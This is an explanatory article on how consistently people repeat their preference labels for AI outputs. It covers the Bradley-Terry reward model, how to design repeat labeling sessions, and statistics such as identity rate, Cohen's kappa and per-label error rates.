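# Test-retest reliability of human preference labels and the choice of an equality threshold

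## What a repeated preference label can and cannot show

A preference label records which of two AI outputs a person judged better. Developers of language models use these labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs. They then use the scores to train the language model further. The test-retest reliability of the labels is how consistently a person gives the same label when shown the same pair again on a later day.

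Suppose a labeler compares two answers on Monday and prefers answer A. On Thursday she sees the same pair again, with her earlier choice hidden, and prefers answer B. The developer of a reward model could keep Monday's label, keep Thursday's, treat the two answers as equal, or drop the pair. Each option requires a guess about why the label changed.

### From labels to a reward model

These labels are usually collected for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its basic form, in which developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimize the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model.

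The collecting itself looks simple. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query from their own ChatGPT history with two responses side by side, and chose the one they would rather receive on a five-point scale that ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After quality checks the researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people, and 148 of those judgments were ties. (Ten participants came back three days later to judge some pairs again, which is unusual.)

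To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. A's chance of winning is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2 and 95% when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels.

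The Monday and Thursday labels can go into that expression (own calculation, for one pair in isolation). With Monday's label alone, the loss keeps falling as r_A rises further above r_B, so only the other training pairs and any penalty on extreme scores limit the gap. With both labels, the summed loss is smallest when r_A = r_B. Two opposite labels therefore affect the scores exactly as two "equal" labels would under the coding in *RENEW* (2026), where 0 and 1 mean a win for one side or the other and 0.5 means equal preference. If three out of four labels favored A, the loss would be smallest at a gap of ln 3, about 1.1.

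Standard training therefore already resolves the opening question by giving the two answers the same score. Whether that is a good solution depends on the formula's assumptions about noise. The formula assumes that the chance of a given choice depends only on the score gap, so a careful labeler and a tired one would be equally inconsistent on the same pair, and a gap of 1 would produce as much inconsistency between two poems as between two pieces of code. It also assumes that repeated labels are independent draws with the same odds, so Thursday's choice is unaffected by memory of Monday's, by drift or by new information.

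Under these assumptions, some reversals are bound to happen. If the labeler picks A with probability p in each session, independently, her label reverses with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% at a gap of 0, 39% at a gap of 1, 21% at 2 and 9% at 3 (own calculation). A labeler who never reversed on closely matched pairs would fit Bradley-Terry less well than one who did.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that the formula calculates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, while real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair. In practice, almost nobody can check that frequency from the training data. Repeats are rare partly because of cost. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good preference data can be expensive and slow to collect at scale, and repeating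 a comparison means paying again for a pair that already has a label. Even with many repeats, the frequency would not measure importance. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements the same gap.

### Strength, session error and the equality threshold

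An ordinal label records only which of two items the labeler thinks is better, or that they are equal if the form allows it. A cardinal label records an amount, either a score for one item or a strength of preference between two. Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal labels by asking labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Ordinal five-point scales also carry some information about strength, so it makes sense to treat them as coarse cardinal labels, although Whitfill and Slocum rightly would not accept them as properly cardinal, since nothing guarantees that a 5 is worth five times a 1.

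A simple model connects the two formats. Let x be the strength of preference that the labeler feels in a given session, positive when she leans toward A and negative when she leans toward B. Then

x₁ = d + e₁ on Monday, and x₂ = d + e₂ on Thursday.

The lasting difference d is the part of x that stays the same across sessions, and the session error e is the part that changes even though the pair has not. A cardinal label records x, more or less finely. An ordinal label records only the sign of x, unless the labeler may also answer "equal". In that case, she answers A when x is above the equality threshold δ, B when x is below −δ, and "equal" otherwise.

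For example, a labeler might have a mild, lasting lean toward A, with d = 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a clear preference. If her session error is +0.2 on Monday and −0.6 on Thursday, her perceived preference is +0.5 and then −0.3. If she must pick a winner, she chooses A and then B. With an equality threshold of δ = 0.4, her labels are A and then "equal", and with δ = 0.6 both are "equal". The higher threshold makes her labels consistent, but they no longer show that she leans toward A.

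Bradley-Terry is a special case of this model. If δ is zero and the session error follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell shape with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution), the probability of choosing A is exactly σ(d). However, d is one labeler's lasting difference, whereas r_A − r_B is normally a single number for all labelers. The "noise" around r_A − r_B therefore combines each person's session error with lasting differences of opinion between people.

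Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence against the logistic shape. In their data of over 25,000 judgments, the stated amounts cluster more tightly around the middle, and thin out faster toward the extremes, than a logistic curve would. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the amounts are pooled over many pairs, so their distribution reflects differences between pairs as well as people's inconsistency on a single pair. Bradley-Terry restricts only that inconsistency, which cardinal labels from two sessions would show more directly.

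We can learn very little about d or e from a single repeated pair. When d is zero and the labeler must choose, she still gives the same label twice half the time, so a match does not prove that she has a preference. We can estimate the size of the session error only from many repeated pairs.

### Why a label changes

"Session error" is a catch-all for quite different kinds of change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for causes in PRISM, an existing dataset in which some people had scored the same chatbot reply several times on a scale up to 100.

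A rater's label can change between sessions because of inattention. One person gave a score of 47 in one session and 1 in the other to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and the researchers suspect that the person had not read it when giving the 47. Inattention leaves the lasting difference d intact but makes one session unreliable, so the right response would be to trust the other session, if we knew which it was. In a near-tie, the label can change without anyone making a mistake, because d is close to zero and a small session error tips the choice. A reward model should then learn equal or nearly equal scores for the two replies.

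The labeler may also have changed her criterion. One PRISM participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which reading came to mind. In the model, she has two lasting differences, one for each criterion, and averaging her labels would mix the two without measuring either. Clearer instructions would help more than extra labels.

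Changes of this kind can have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings. In *Inanna's Descent*, the start of a function moved one step earlier or later between readings 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. The study had a single reader, the task was far from preference labeling, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that session errors are independent.

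The labeler may also have changed her mind. Suppose she learned on Wednesday that the medical advice in answer A is out of date. Then d itself has changed, Thursday's label is better than Monday's, and averaging the two discards what she learned. Some labels may reflect no preference at all, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue of a participant who scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

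They assigned these causes after the fact, to ratings that other researchers had collected, so the examples show possible causes but don't prove the cause in any one case. A third session would not identify the cause either. The sequence A, B, B fits a change of mind, but a labeler who finds the two options nearly tied would also choose B again about half the time.

### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

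Researchers report how well different labelers agree with each other more often than how well a labeler agrees with their own earlier labels. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels.

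But 71.4% agreement could mean that the experts hold different lasting views, or that they share one view but apply it inconsistently. In the second case, 71.4% is too low a ceiling for a model's agreement with the experts. Suppose that there are no ties, that all the experts share the same favorite in every pair, and that each independently misses it at the same rate. Each expert would then pick the favorite about 83% of the time, and a model that always picked it would match individual expert labels at that rate (own calculation). Having the experts label the same pairs again in a later session could distinguish the two cases. If they reproduced their own labels 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between them. If they did so only about 71% of the time, session error could account for all of it.

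Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, measured how often the same people agreed with themselves and with each other. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 texts for each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive language, then relabeled them two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers do not explain the result. These figures should not be taken as typical, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier labelers had disagreed, and none of the tasks was a preference comparison.

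The same paper proposes that high self-agreement with low agreement between people points to differing perspectives, while low values on both point to an ambiguous task or poor work. This is a sensible first guess, but the only test of it found no support. Two researchers, with a third to help settle disagreements, classified texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classes were not significantly related to the agreement measures (p = 0.26). The researchers also had trouble agreeing on the classes.

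The remaining combination, where labelers agree with each other more than with themselves, supports a firmer inference. If session errors are independent and nothing else changes between sessions, this cannot happen on average, though it can appear in a sample by chance (own calculation). Finding it is a reason to check for something that changed for all labelers at once, such as the instructions.

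### Reliability and validity

A measurement can be reliable (it repeats) without being valid (it measures the right thing). A labeler who always picks the longer answer gives every repeated pair the same label both times, so her identity rate is 100% (setting aside pairs of equal length). Her labels are perfectly reliable, but a reward model trained on them would learn to score answers by length.

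The case is only slightly exaggerated. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF, and Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based metrics rewarded length, polish or flattery. In the model above, such a habit is part of the lasting difference d because it is the same on Monday and Thursday, so repeat sessions, which reveal only what varies, cannot detect it. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about a labeler who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. She may be entirely consistent, so repeating the task will not reveal the misunderstanding, however many times she does it.

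The more consistent of two labelers is not necessarily the better one. Shvets also gave the Sumerian myths to three families of language models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' repeated labels agreed at 0.50 to 0.85 and the human expert's at 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had devised the labeling scheme. The comparison favors the models because they repeated the task almost immediately. But even if the intervals had been equal, higher agreement would not show that the models had labeled the myths better.

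Unreliability limits how valid labels can be. If a labeler's choices were entirely session error, they could not reflect the quality of the answers or anything else about them. A repeat session can therefore give reason to distrust the labels, but high agreement between sessions removes only one reason for doubt.

### How rarely anyone checks

Abercrombie and colleagues also counted how often language researchers report self-agreement. On 14 September 2022 they searched the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main archive, and got 138 results. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 56 remained, less than 0.07% of the more than 80,000 papers in the archive.

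That percentage overstates the neglect, since many papers in the archive involve no human labeling, as the reviewers acknowledge. Over half of the 56 papers concern machine translation, where self-agreement has become a fairly regular check on human quality ratings. Fifteen do not give enough information to work out the time between the first label and the repeat. When the papers give a reason for repeating labels, it is usually quality control, and none raises the possibility that a changed label might be informative in itself.

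The search also predates ChatGPT by two months, so it covers little of the preference labeling that followed. Some newer work does include checks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the responses reversed. All the repeat ratings fell within one point of the originals. This standard is lenient, since two ratings picked at random from the five points would meet it 52% of the time (own calculation), but 100% is still well above chance. The large preference datasets offer less evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets because they allow comparisons within one person's ratings. In more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

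## Designing the repeat session

Large preference datasets contain few repeated pairs, so researchers who want to know how stable their own labels are usually have to call labelers back and show them some of the old pairs again. Even with the same people and the same task, the choice of which pairs to repeat can alone change the identity rate (the share of repeated pairs that receive exactly the same label both times) from 82% to 96%.

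### Which pairs to repeat

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Like preference labeling, the task offers two options and has no answer key.

In Study Two, the larger of the two experiments, each patient had five features: the years of life the transplant would add, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the operation, and degree of obesity. Participants judged 60 scenarios per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Forty-six scenarios paired patients with random features, and two were attention checks in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. The other twelve were six fixed pairs, each shown twice. The researchers swapped the patients'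 sides at random and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. Study One used four features, including past crimes and drinking, and repeated its six pairs once per session.

In both studies, the researchers designed three of the repeated pairs so that almost everyone would choose the same patient, and three so that people would disagree. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that went to the patient the person chose more often. In Study Two, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones. The difference was smaller in Study One (about 99% against 90% to 95%), but about 92% of all answers to two of the pairs meant to be controversial favored the same patient.

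These stability percentages are higher than the corresponding identity rates would be. Stability cannot fall below 50%, and someone who chose at random 20 times would average 59% (own calculation). If everyone had a stability of 86%, two of a person's answers to the same pair would match about 76% of the time, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. Individual values ranged from 50% to 100%, which raises the average match rate for the controversial pairs to about 80%, compared with about 98% for the uncontroversial ones (own calculation from the reported means and standard deviations). A repeat session with nine uncontroversial pairs for every controversial one would therefore give an identity rate of about 96%, and one with the reverse ratio about 82%.

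Boerstler and colleagues looked for reasons why people changed their answers. Haste doesn't seem to be one, because on the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average (11.4 to 13.7 seconds) than answers that matched it (9.1 to 10.0 seconds). Misclicks can't explain much either, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of cases. The number of differences between the options also doesn't seem to be the reason, since one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and its stability was still 99%.

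The best-supported explanation for the changed answers is that the choices were close. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, then used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, people answered less consistently when the two patients' scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43). The method itself produces some of this correlation, because the repeated answers were used to estimate the weights, and splitting those answers evenly brings the two scores closer together. But the correlation is consistent with the model of a lasting difference plus session error.

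The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models trained on two sessions from the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. For comparison, the researchers generated error-free choices from a fixed rule, and models trained on different sessions of those choices agreed 88.6% of the time. They conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. People may instead keep the same rule but apply it with random errors, which would also lower agreement. In either case, a developer would get noticeably different models by training on labels from different sessions.

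For someone choosing pairs to repeat, there are three realistic options. Repeating only close pairs gives the most information about where labels are unstable, but the resulting rate is too low for the dataset as a whole. A simple random sample gives the right rate on average, though it may contain too few close pairs to study them separately. A random sample stratified by difficulty solves both problems: the researcher sorts the dataset into difficulty groups, draws pairs at random within each group, and weights the results by each group's share of the dataset:

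identity rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w is a group's share of the dataset and r is the identity rate among its repeated pairs. If 70% of the pairs in the dataset are easy, with an identity rate of 98%, and 30% are close, with a rate of 80%, the rate for the whole dataset is 92.6%. A researcher who repeated equal numbers from each group and did not apply the weights would report 89% (own calculation).

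Any measure of a pair's difficulty has to use information available before the repeat session, such as the labeler's response time, her stated strength of preference, or the score gap from an existing reward model. Disagreement between labelers can also serve as a rough measure, but a pair that divides people can still be easy for individual labelers. On each of the three controversial pairs in Study Two, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer.

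### How long to wait

If the second session comes too soon, labelers remember their answers. Suppose a labeler would repeat 75% of her labels if she judged every pair afresh, but she remembers and repeats her first answer on a fifth of the pairs. Her identity rate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% (own calculation). If it comes too late, she may have changed her mind for good reasons, and some of her colleagues will have left.

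Experiments with gambles give some idea of how much the gap between repeats matters. In Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, 155 people (after exclusions) chose between the same pairs of gambles in four rounds within one sitting. Two answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time, and less often when more rounds lay between them. One extra round would lower a match rate of 81% to about 78% (own calculation from their fitted model). In a second experiment, 28 people completed twelve rounds on three days within a week, and 76.0% of answers matched. After the researchers accounted for the number of rounds in between, it made no difference whether two answers came from the same day or different days.

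So a night's break may do little by itself, and filling the gap with other judgments probably helps. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of rounds and elapsed time, because they increased together. A distinctive poem is also easier to remember than a list of probabilities, which suggests that AI outputs need a longer gap than gambles do. There is no standard length. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks, and the memory study mentioned earlier used a three-day gap.

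A researcher who is unsure how long the gap should be can assign gaps at random, for example two, seven or fourteen days, and compare the identity rates. A high rate at two days followed by a lower, level rate at seven and fourteen would suggest that labelers remembered their first answers at two days. A steady decline would fit changing opinions, though slow forgetting could produce the same pattern. Asking labelers after the second label whether they recognized the pair also helps, but it can't settle the matter either, because memorable pairs tend to be clear-cut and may have a higher identity rate for that reason alone.

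### How many sessions

Two sessions are enough to estimate an identity rate. The main reason to run more is to find out whether labelers become more consistent with practice.

Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, tested whether people make risky choices more consistently when they repeat them. According to Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009), in *Mixture models of choice under risk*, 53 students at the University of York made the same 100 choices between two lotteries on five days over two weeks, in a different order each day. At the end, each student played one of their 500 chosen lotteries for real, with prizes of up to £150. Hey found that the noise in the choices declined with repetition for some students and stayed high for others. According to Spicer and colleagues, choices in consecutive sessions matched 89.8% of the time on average, and consistency generally rose across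 the five sessions.

Practice made people more consistent on average, but not everyone improved. Spicer and colleagues also found that consistency rose, especially sharply after the earliest comparison. Their comparison with Hey suggests that the time between answers doesn't explain differences in consistency on its own. Hey's students answered days apart and still repeated their choices more often than people who answered within one sitting, but the prizes were larger, the display was different, and Hey's figure covers only neighboring sessions.

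*Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* (2023) found less noise in people's answers after repeated exposure to two standard tests of attitudes to risk. It suggests that later answers represent a person's preferences more accurately, which it takes as a reason to measure people after they have gained experience. Spicer and colleagues' results make this less certain. As their participants became more consistent, they did not choose the gamble with the higher expected value more often, and in the first experiment they chose it less often. They seem to have relied increasingly on simple rules for avoiding the worst outcome. A labeler could likewise become more consistent by adopting a simple rule such as choosing the longer answer.

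The labelers in a reliability check should have as much practice as the people whose labels train the reward model. If beginners produce the training labels, a check on experienced labelers will overstate the reliability of those labels. With three or more equally spaced sessions, a practice effect appears as a higher identity rate between the second and third sessions than between the first and second.

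More sessions can also help separate learning from indifference. People who are learning should change their answers less as the sessions go on, while people who are indifferent between two options can keep switching indefinitely. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) studied this question in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, with an experiment in which 308 people saw 15 sets of lotteries five times each without feedback.

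With a fixed number of labels, getting these benefits means repeating fewer pairs. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, a participant who finished every session answered each repeated pair 20 times, which allows 190 comparisons between two answers to the same pair. But all the evidence on controversial choices comes from three pairs, so it supports conclusions about those three much better than conclusions about close kidney decisions in general. A developer who has 300 extra labels and wants the identity rate of a whole dataset should repeat 300 pairs once rather than 30 pairs ten times.

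### Swapping sides and hiding earlier answers

Some labelers favor whichever answer appears on the left. If the repeat session keeps both answers in the same positions, this habit makes the labels look more reliable than they are. A labeler who always picks the left answer has an identity rate of 100% when the positions stay the same and 0% when the researcher swaps them.

A less extreme labeler might pick the left answer regardless of content on 10% of pairs and repeat her label 80% of the time on the rest. Her identity rate would be 82% with fixed sides and 72% with swapped sides (own calculation). Keeping the sides fixed isolates the effect of time, while swapping every pair makes repeats harder to recognize but mixes the side habit with session error. Swapping a random half of the pairs is better, because the difference between the two rates then shows how often position decides the label.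 Ghafouri and colleagues also treat repetition over time and randomized order as separate checks. They use repetition to detect answers without a preference behind them, and randomized order to detect labelers who settle for the first acceptable option.

When the repeat session swaps the positions of the two answers on the screen, each label still has to refer to the same answer as before. If someone records "left" and "right" without converting them to answers, a true identity rate of 80% will appear as 20% on the swapped pairs (when labelers must choose a winner). An identity rate well below 50% on those pairs is therefore a reason to check the code as well as the labelers.

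The form should leave out the previous label and mix the repeated pairs with new ones. A labeler who sees only old pairs can guess that someone is testing her consistency, and may take more care than usual. Repeated pairs made up 10% of each session in Boerstler and colleagues' Study One and 20% in Study Two. Researchers can probably shuffle the order of the pairs freely. Spicer and colleagues compared rounds that presented gambles in the same order with rounds that did not, and found strong evidence that matching the order made no difference to consistency.

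Boerstler and colleagues disguised repeats by shuffling features, but this isn't possible with most AI outputs, because moving the paragraphs of an answer changes the answer. Response times offer a partial check on whether labelers recognize repeated pairs. If they answer those pairs much faster than new pairs of similar difficulty in the same session, they probably recognize them.

### Which labelers to recall

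People who come back for a second session may be more diligent than those who don't. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, only 29 of the 82 people completed all 600 judgments, and the analysis covers the 52 who completed at least 300. The researchers had also restricted recruitment to people with a 98% approval rating on earlier tasks, and they discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. These precautions make sense in a study of moral preferences, but they probably make the stability figures higher than they would be for an unselected group.

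Dropout between sessions can inflate the measured identity rate substantially. If 60% of labelers return and have an identity rate of 85%, while the rest would have had 70%, the rate for all labelers is 79% (own calculation). The second session has no data on the labelers who dropped out, but their first-session data can hint at this bias. If they answered faster, failed more attention checks or agreed less with other labelers than those who returned did, the measured rate is probably too high.

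The simplest approach is to put repeats into labelers' ordinary paid work, so that nobody has to volunteer for a separate session. Drawing the repeats at random from the list of labels also helps, because a labeler who produced a tenth of the dataset will then supply about a tenth of the repeats. A session that recalls only the most trusted labelers measures best-case reliability.

Spicer and colleagues used gambles with an obviously better option to identify and exclude people who were choosing at random, then left those gambles out of the consistency rate. Including them would have inflated the rate, because everyone who remained had passed that test. A developer who excludes inattentive labelers from the repeat analysis should also remove their labels from the training data. Otherwise, the reported reliability will describe a cleaner dataset than the one used to train the reward model.

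### How many pairs

For independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true identity rate and n is the number of repeated pairs. At an identity rate of 75%, about 72 pairs give a margin of ±10 percentage points and about 288 give ±5 (own calculation). Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. These numbers apply to each rate that the researcher wants to report, so a margin of ±10 points in each of three difficulty groups would require about 216 pairs if the rate were 75% in all of them.

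Several pairs from one labeler count for less than the same number from different labelers. A careful labeler repeats nearly all her labels and a careless one reverses many of hers, so after a few pairs we have a fair idea of which kind of labeler she is. Further pairs from her add little information about everyone else. If each labeler repeats m pairs, the equivalent number of independent pairs is roughly

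n / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where c is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same labeler. Boerstler and colleagues' estimate of how much people differed in stability implies a c of about 0.14 for closely matched pairs (own calculation, which converts their stability figures into match rates and is only approximate). With that value, 288 repeated pairs at an identity rate of 75% give these margins:

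| Labelers | Pairs per labeler | Equivalent independent pairs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 1 | 288 | ±5 points |
| 72 | 4 | 203 | ±6 points |
| 24 | 12 | 113 | ±8 points |
| 12 | 24 | 68 | ±10 points |

A researcher with the actual data doesn't need to assume a value for c. She can repeatedly resample whole labelers at random, recalculate the identity rate each time, and see how much it varies. If many labelers repeat the same few pairs, she also needs to resample the pairs, because the rate depends on which pairs she chose.

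The penalty for clustering applies only when the labelers are a sample from a larger pool. A company that wants to know how reliable its own five labelers are should collect enough repeated pairs from each of them and weight their rates by how many labels each contributes to the dataset.

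## Calculating agreement between two sessions

After a repeat session, a researcher has two labels for every repeated pair and can count how often each combination occurs. In the invented example below, labelers judged 200 pairs twice and could answer A, "equal" or B. (All figures derived from this table are own calculations.)

| Session one (rows), session two (columns) | A | Equal | B | Total |
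|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 18 | 12 | 80 |
| Equal | 16 | 24 | 14 | 54 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 40 | 66 |
| Total | 76 | 58 | 66 | 200 |

A researcher could truthfully report either 57% or 80% agreement for these labels, depending on which cells she counts.

### Identity, reversal and direction

The identity rate is the sum of the three diagonal cells divided by the total, or (50 + 24 + 40) / 200 = 57%. It estimates the share of labels that would stay the same if the developer collected them again from the same people, so it helps the developer decide whether one label per pair is enough.

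The reversal rate includes only the pairs that switched from one winner to the other: (12 + 10) / 200 = 11%. These changes do the most damage in training, because a reversed label pushes the two scores in the opposite direction, while a change to "equal" only pulls them together. The reversal rate therefore indicates how much contradictory training signal a developer can expect. The other 64 pairs whose labels changed (32%) moved between a winner and "equal".

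Directional agreement excludes every pair labeled "equal" in either session. This removes 88 of the 200 pairs, probably the harder ones. Of the remaining 112, 90 had the same winner both times, which is 80.4%. This figure is useful to a developer who wants to know whether labelers can reliably tell two answers apart when they feel able to choose.

Most pairs in a dataset are labeled only once, though, so the developer can't tell which would have had a winner both times. The reliability of a single recorded winner should therefore be calculated from all 146 pairs that had a winner in session one. Of these, 90 (61.6%) kept the same winner in session two, 34 (23.3%) became "equal" and 22 (15.1%) reversed.

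The distinction matters for the repeat check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). All 75 pairs had a winner in the first session. The paper calls the result directional agreement, but its definition requires the same response to win both times, so a pair that became a tie in the second session would count as a change. The comparable figure in the invented table is 61.6%, not 80.4%.

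"Equal" is the least stable label in the table. Labelers repeated it for 24 of 54 pairs (44%), compared with 50 of 80 for A (63%) and 40 of 66 for B (61%). In the model of a lasting difference plus session error, this happens because error in either direction can move a preference out of the equality band, while a preference above the band changes label only if it moves down. The rate for "equal" is 17 percentage points below the combined rate for A and B, with a margin of about ±15 if the pairs are independent. With real data, that difference would be just large enough to take seriously. A developer who plans to train on ties should check their repeat rate separately, because when ties are rare, the identity rate can be good even if ties are unstable.

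### Agreement beyond chance

Some labels would match by chance even if the two sessions were unrelated. In the example, labelers chose A for 40% of pairs in session one and 38% in session two. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both labels would be A for 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2% of pairs. The same calculation gives 7.8% for "equal" and 10.9% for B, so total chance agreement is 33.9%.

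Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how far the labelers got from chance agreement toward perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.570 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.35. The labelers achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa is most useful for comparing label sets with different numbers of options or different mixes of labels. An identity rate of 57% is poor for a form with two options, where random answers match half the time, but would be respectable for a form with seven. Correcting for chance also matters when one label is much more common than the others. Shvets needed kappa to measure how consistently the expert reader of the Sumerian myths placed segment boundaries. Most lines of a myth do not start a new segment, so two readings would match on most lines even if the reader had placed the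 boundaries at random.

Correcting for chance agreement can also make kappa misleading when it is reported alone. Suppose a newer model beats an older one in 90% of comparisons in both sessions, and 90% of the labels match. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa is 0.44. If each model had won half the comparisons, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 (own calculation). The low kappa means that labelers were not very consistent about *which* pairs the older model won. This matters if the developer wants to learn from those exceptions, but much less if she only wants to know which model wins more often.

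It therefore makes sense to report both kappa and the raw percentage. Abercrombie and colleagues used the raw percentage as their main measure because researchers who collect each label only once implicitly assume 100% self-agreement, and the raw percentage shows directly how wrong that assumption is.

### From agreement to an error rate

A labeler's two labels for the same pair can differ because of an error in either session. Agreement between sessions therefore understates how often a single label matches the labeler's lasting preference.

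Suppose the labeler must choose A or B, has a lasting preference, and picks the other answer by mistake with probability e in each session, independently. Her two labels match if she makes no error or if she makes two:

I = (1 − e)² + e²

Here I is the agreement between the two sessions. Multiplying out gives 2e² − 2e + (1 − I) = 0, and the solution below one half is

e = (1 − √(2I − 1)) / 2.

If I is 68%, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, and e is 20%. A judge who knew the labeler's lasting preference for every pair would match a single label only 80% of the time. This limits the accuracy a reward model can achieve when tested on single labels.

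| Agreement between sessions (I) | Error rate per label (e) | Best possible match with single labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |
| 75% | 15% | 85% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same formula produced the earlier 83% ceiling for the research-report experts (own calculation), but their 71.4% agreement was between people rather than between sessions.

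Converting agreement into a ceiling can change how good a model looks. The memory study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the labels on pairs that participants had labeled "much better", and participants repeated 73.9% of such labels (34 of 46). That agreement implies a ceiling of about 85%, so the model may have more room to improve than comparing 72.8% with 73.9% suggests. But 46 repeated pairs are too few to show how much. The ceiling could plausibly lie anywhere from 74% to 93% (own calculation, which treats the pairs as independent), and it would be higher if some of the 12 changed labels became ties.

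Psychologists use the same calculation in true-and-error models to study choices between gambles. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) gives an example in which 100 people answer one question twice. In each round 75 of them choose A, and 20 people switch between rounds, which implies an error rate of 11.3%. Errors also pull the share who choose A toward one half, and correcting for this raises it from 75% to 82%. Similarly, noisy labels understate how often people prefer the better of two AI models.

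When the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 2I − 1 = (1 − 2e)², where I is the agreement between sessions and e is the error rate (own calculation). For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked bilingual crowdworkers to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then to label them again two to eight weeks later, half of them in translation. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated 74.5% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.49. Both figures imply an error rate of 15%, although the kappa looks much worse.

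The formula has no solution when agreement is below 50%, because independent errors cannot produce such a low rate except by chance. One person in the hate speech study repeated only 20.0% of their labels, so something systematic must have changed between the sessions. The researchers had shuffled the order of the two answer options, so the person could have clicked in the same place out of habit or misread an option, but the rate alone can't identify the cause.

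In the 200-pair table, the conversion applies only to the 112 pairs with a winner in both sessions. Their directional agreement of 80.4% gives an error rate of 11%. The error rate would probably be higher on a form without an "equal" option, because labelers would also have to pick winners for the close pairs excluded here.

### When the conversion fails

A retest detects only errors that change between sessions. Birnbaum describes an earlier study in which participants sometimes chose between two gambles, one of which always paid at least as much as the other and sometimes more. Two participants chose the worse gamble all 60 times, so the conversion would give them an error rate of zero. They seem to have followed a rule of picking the "safe" gamble, the one with the narrower range of prizes, without comparing the prizes themselves.

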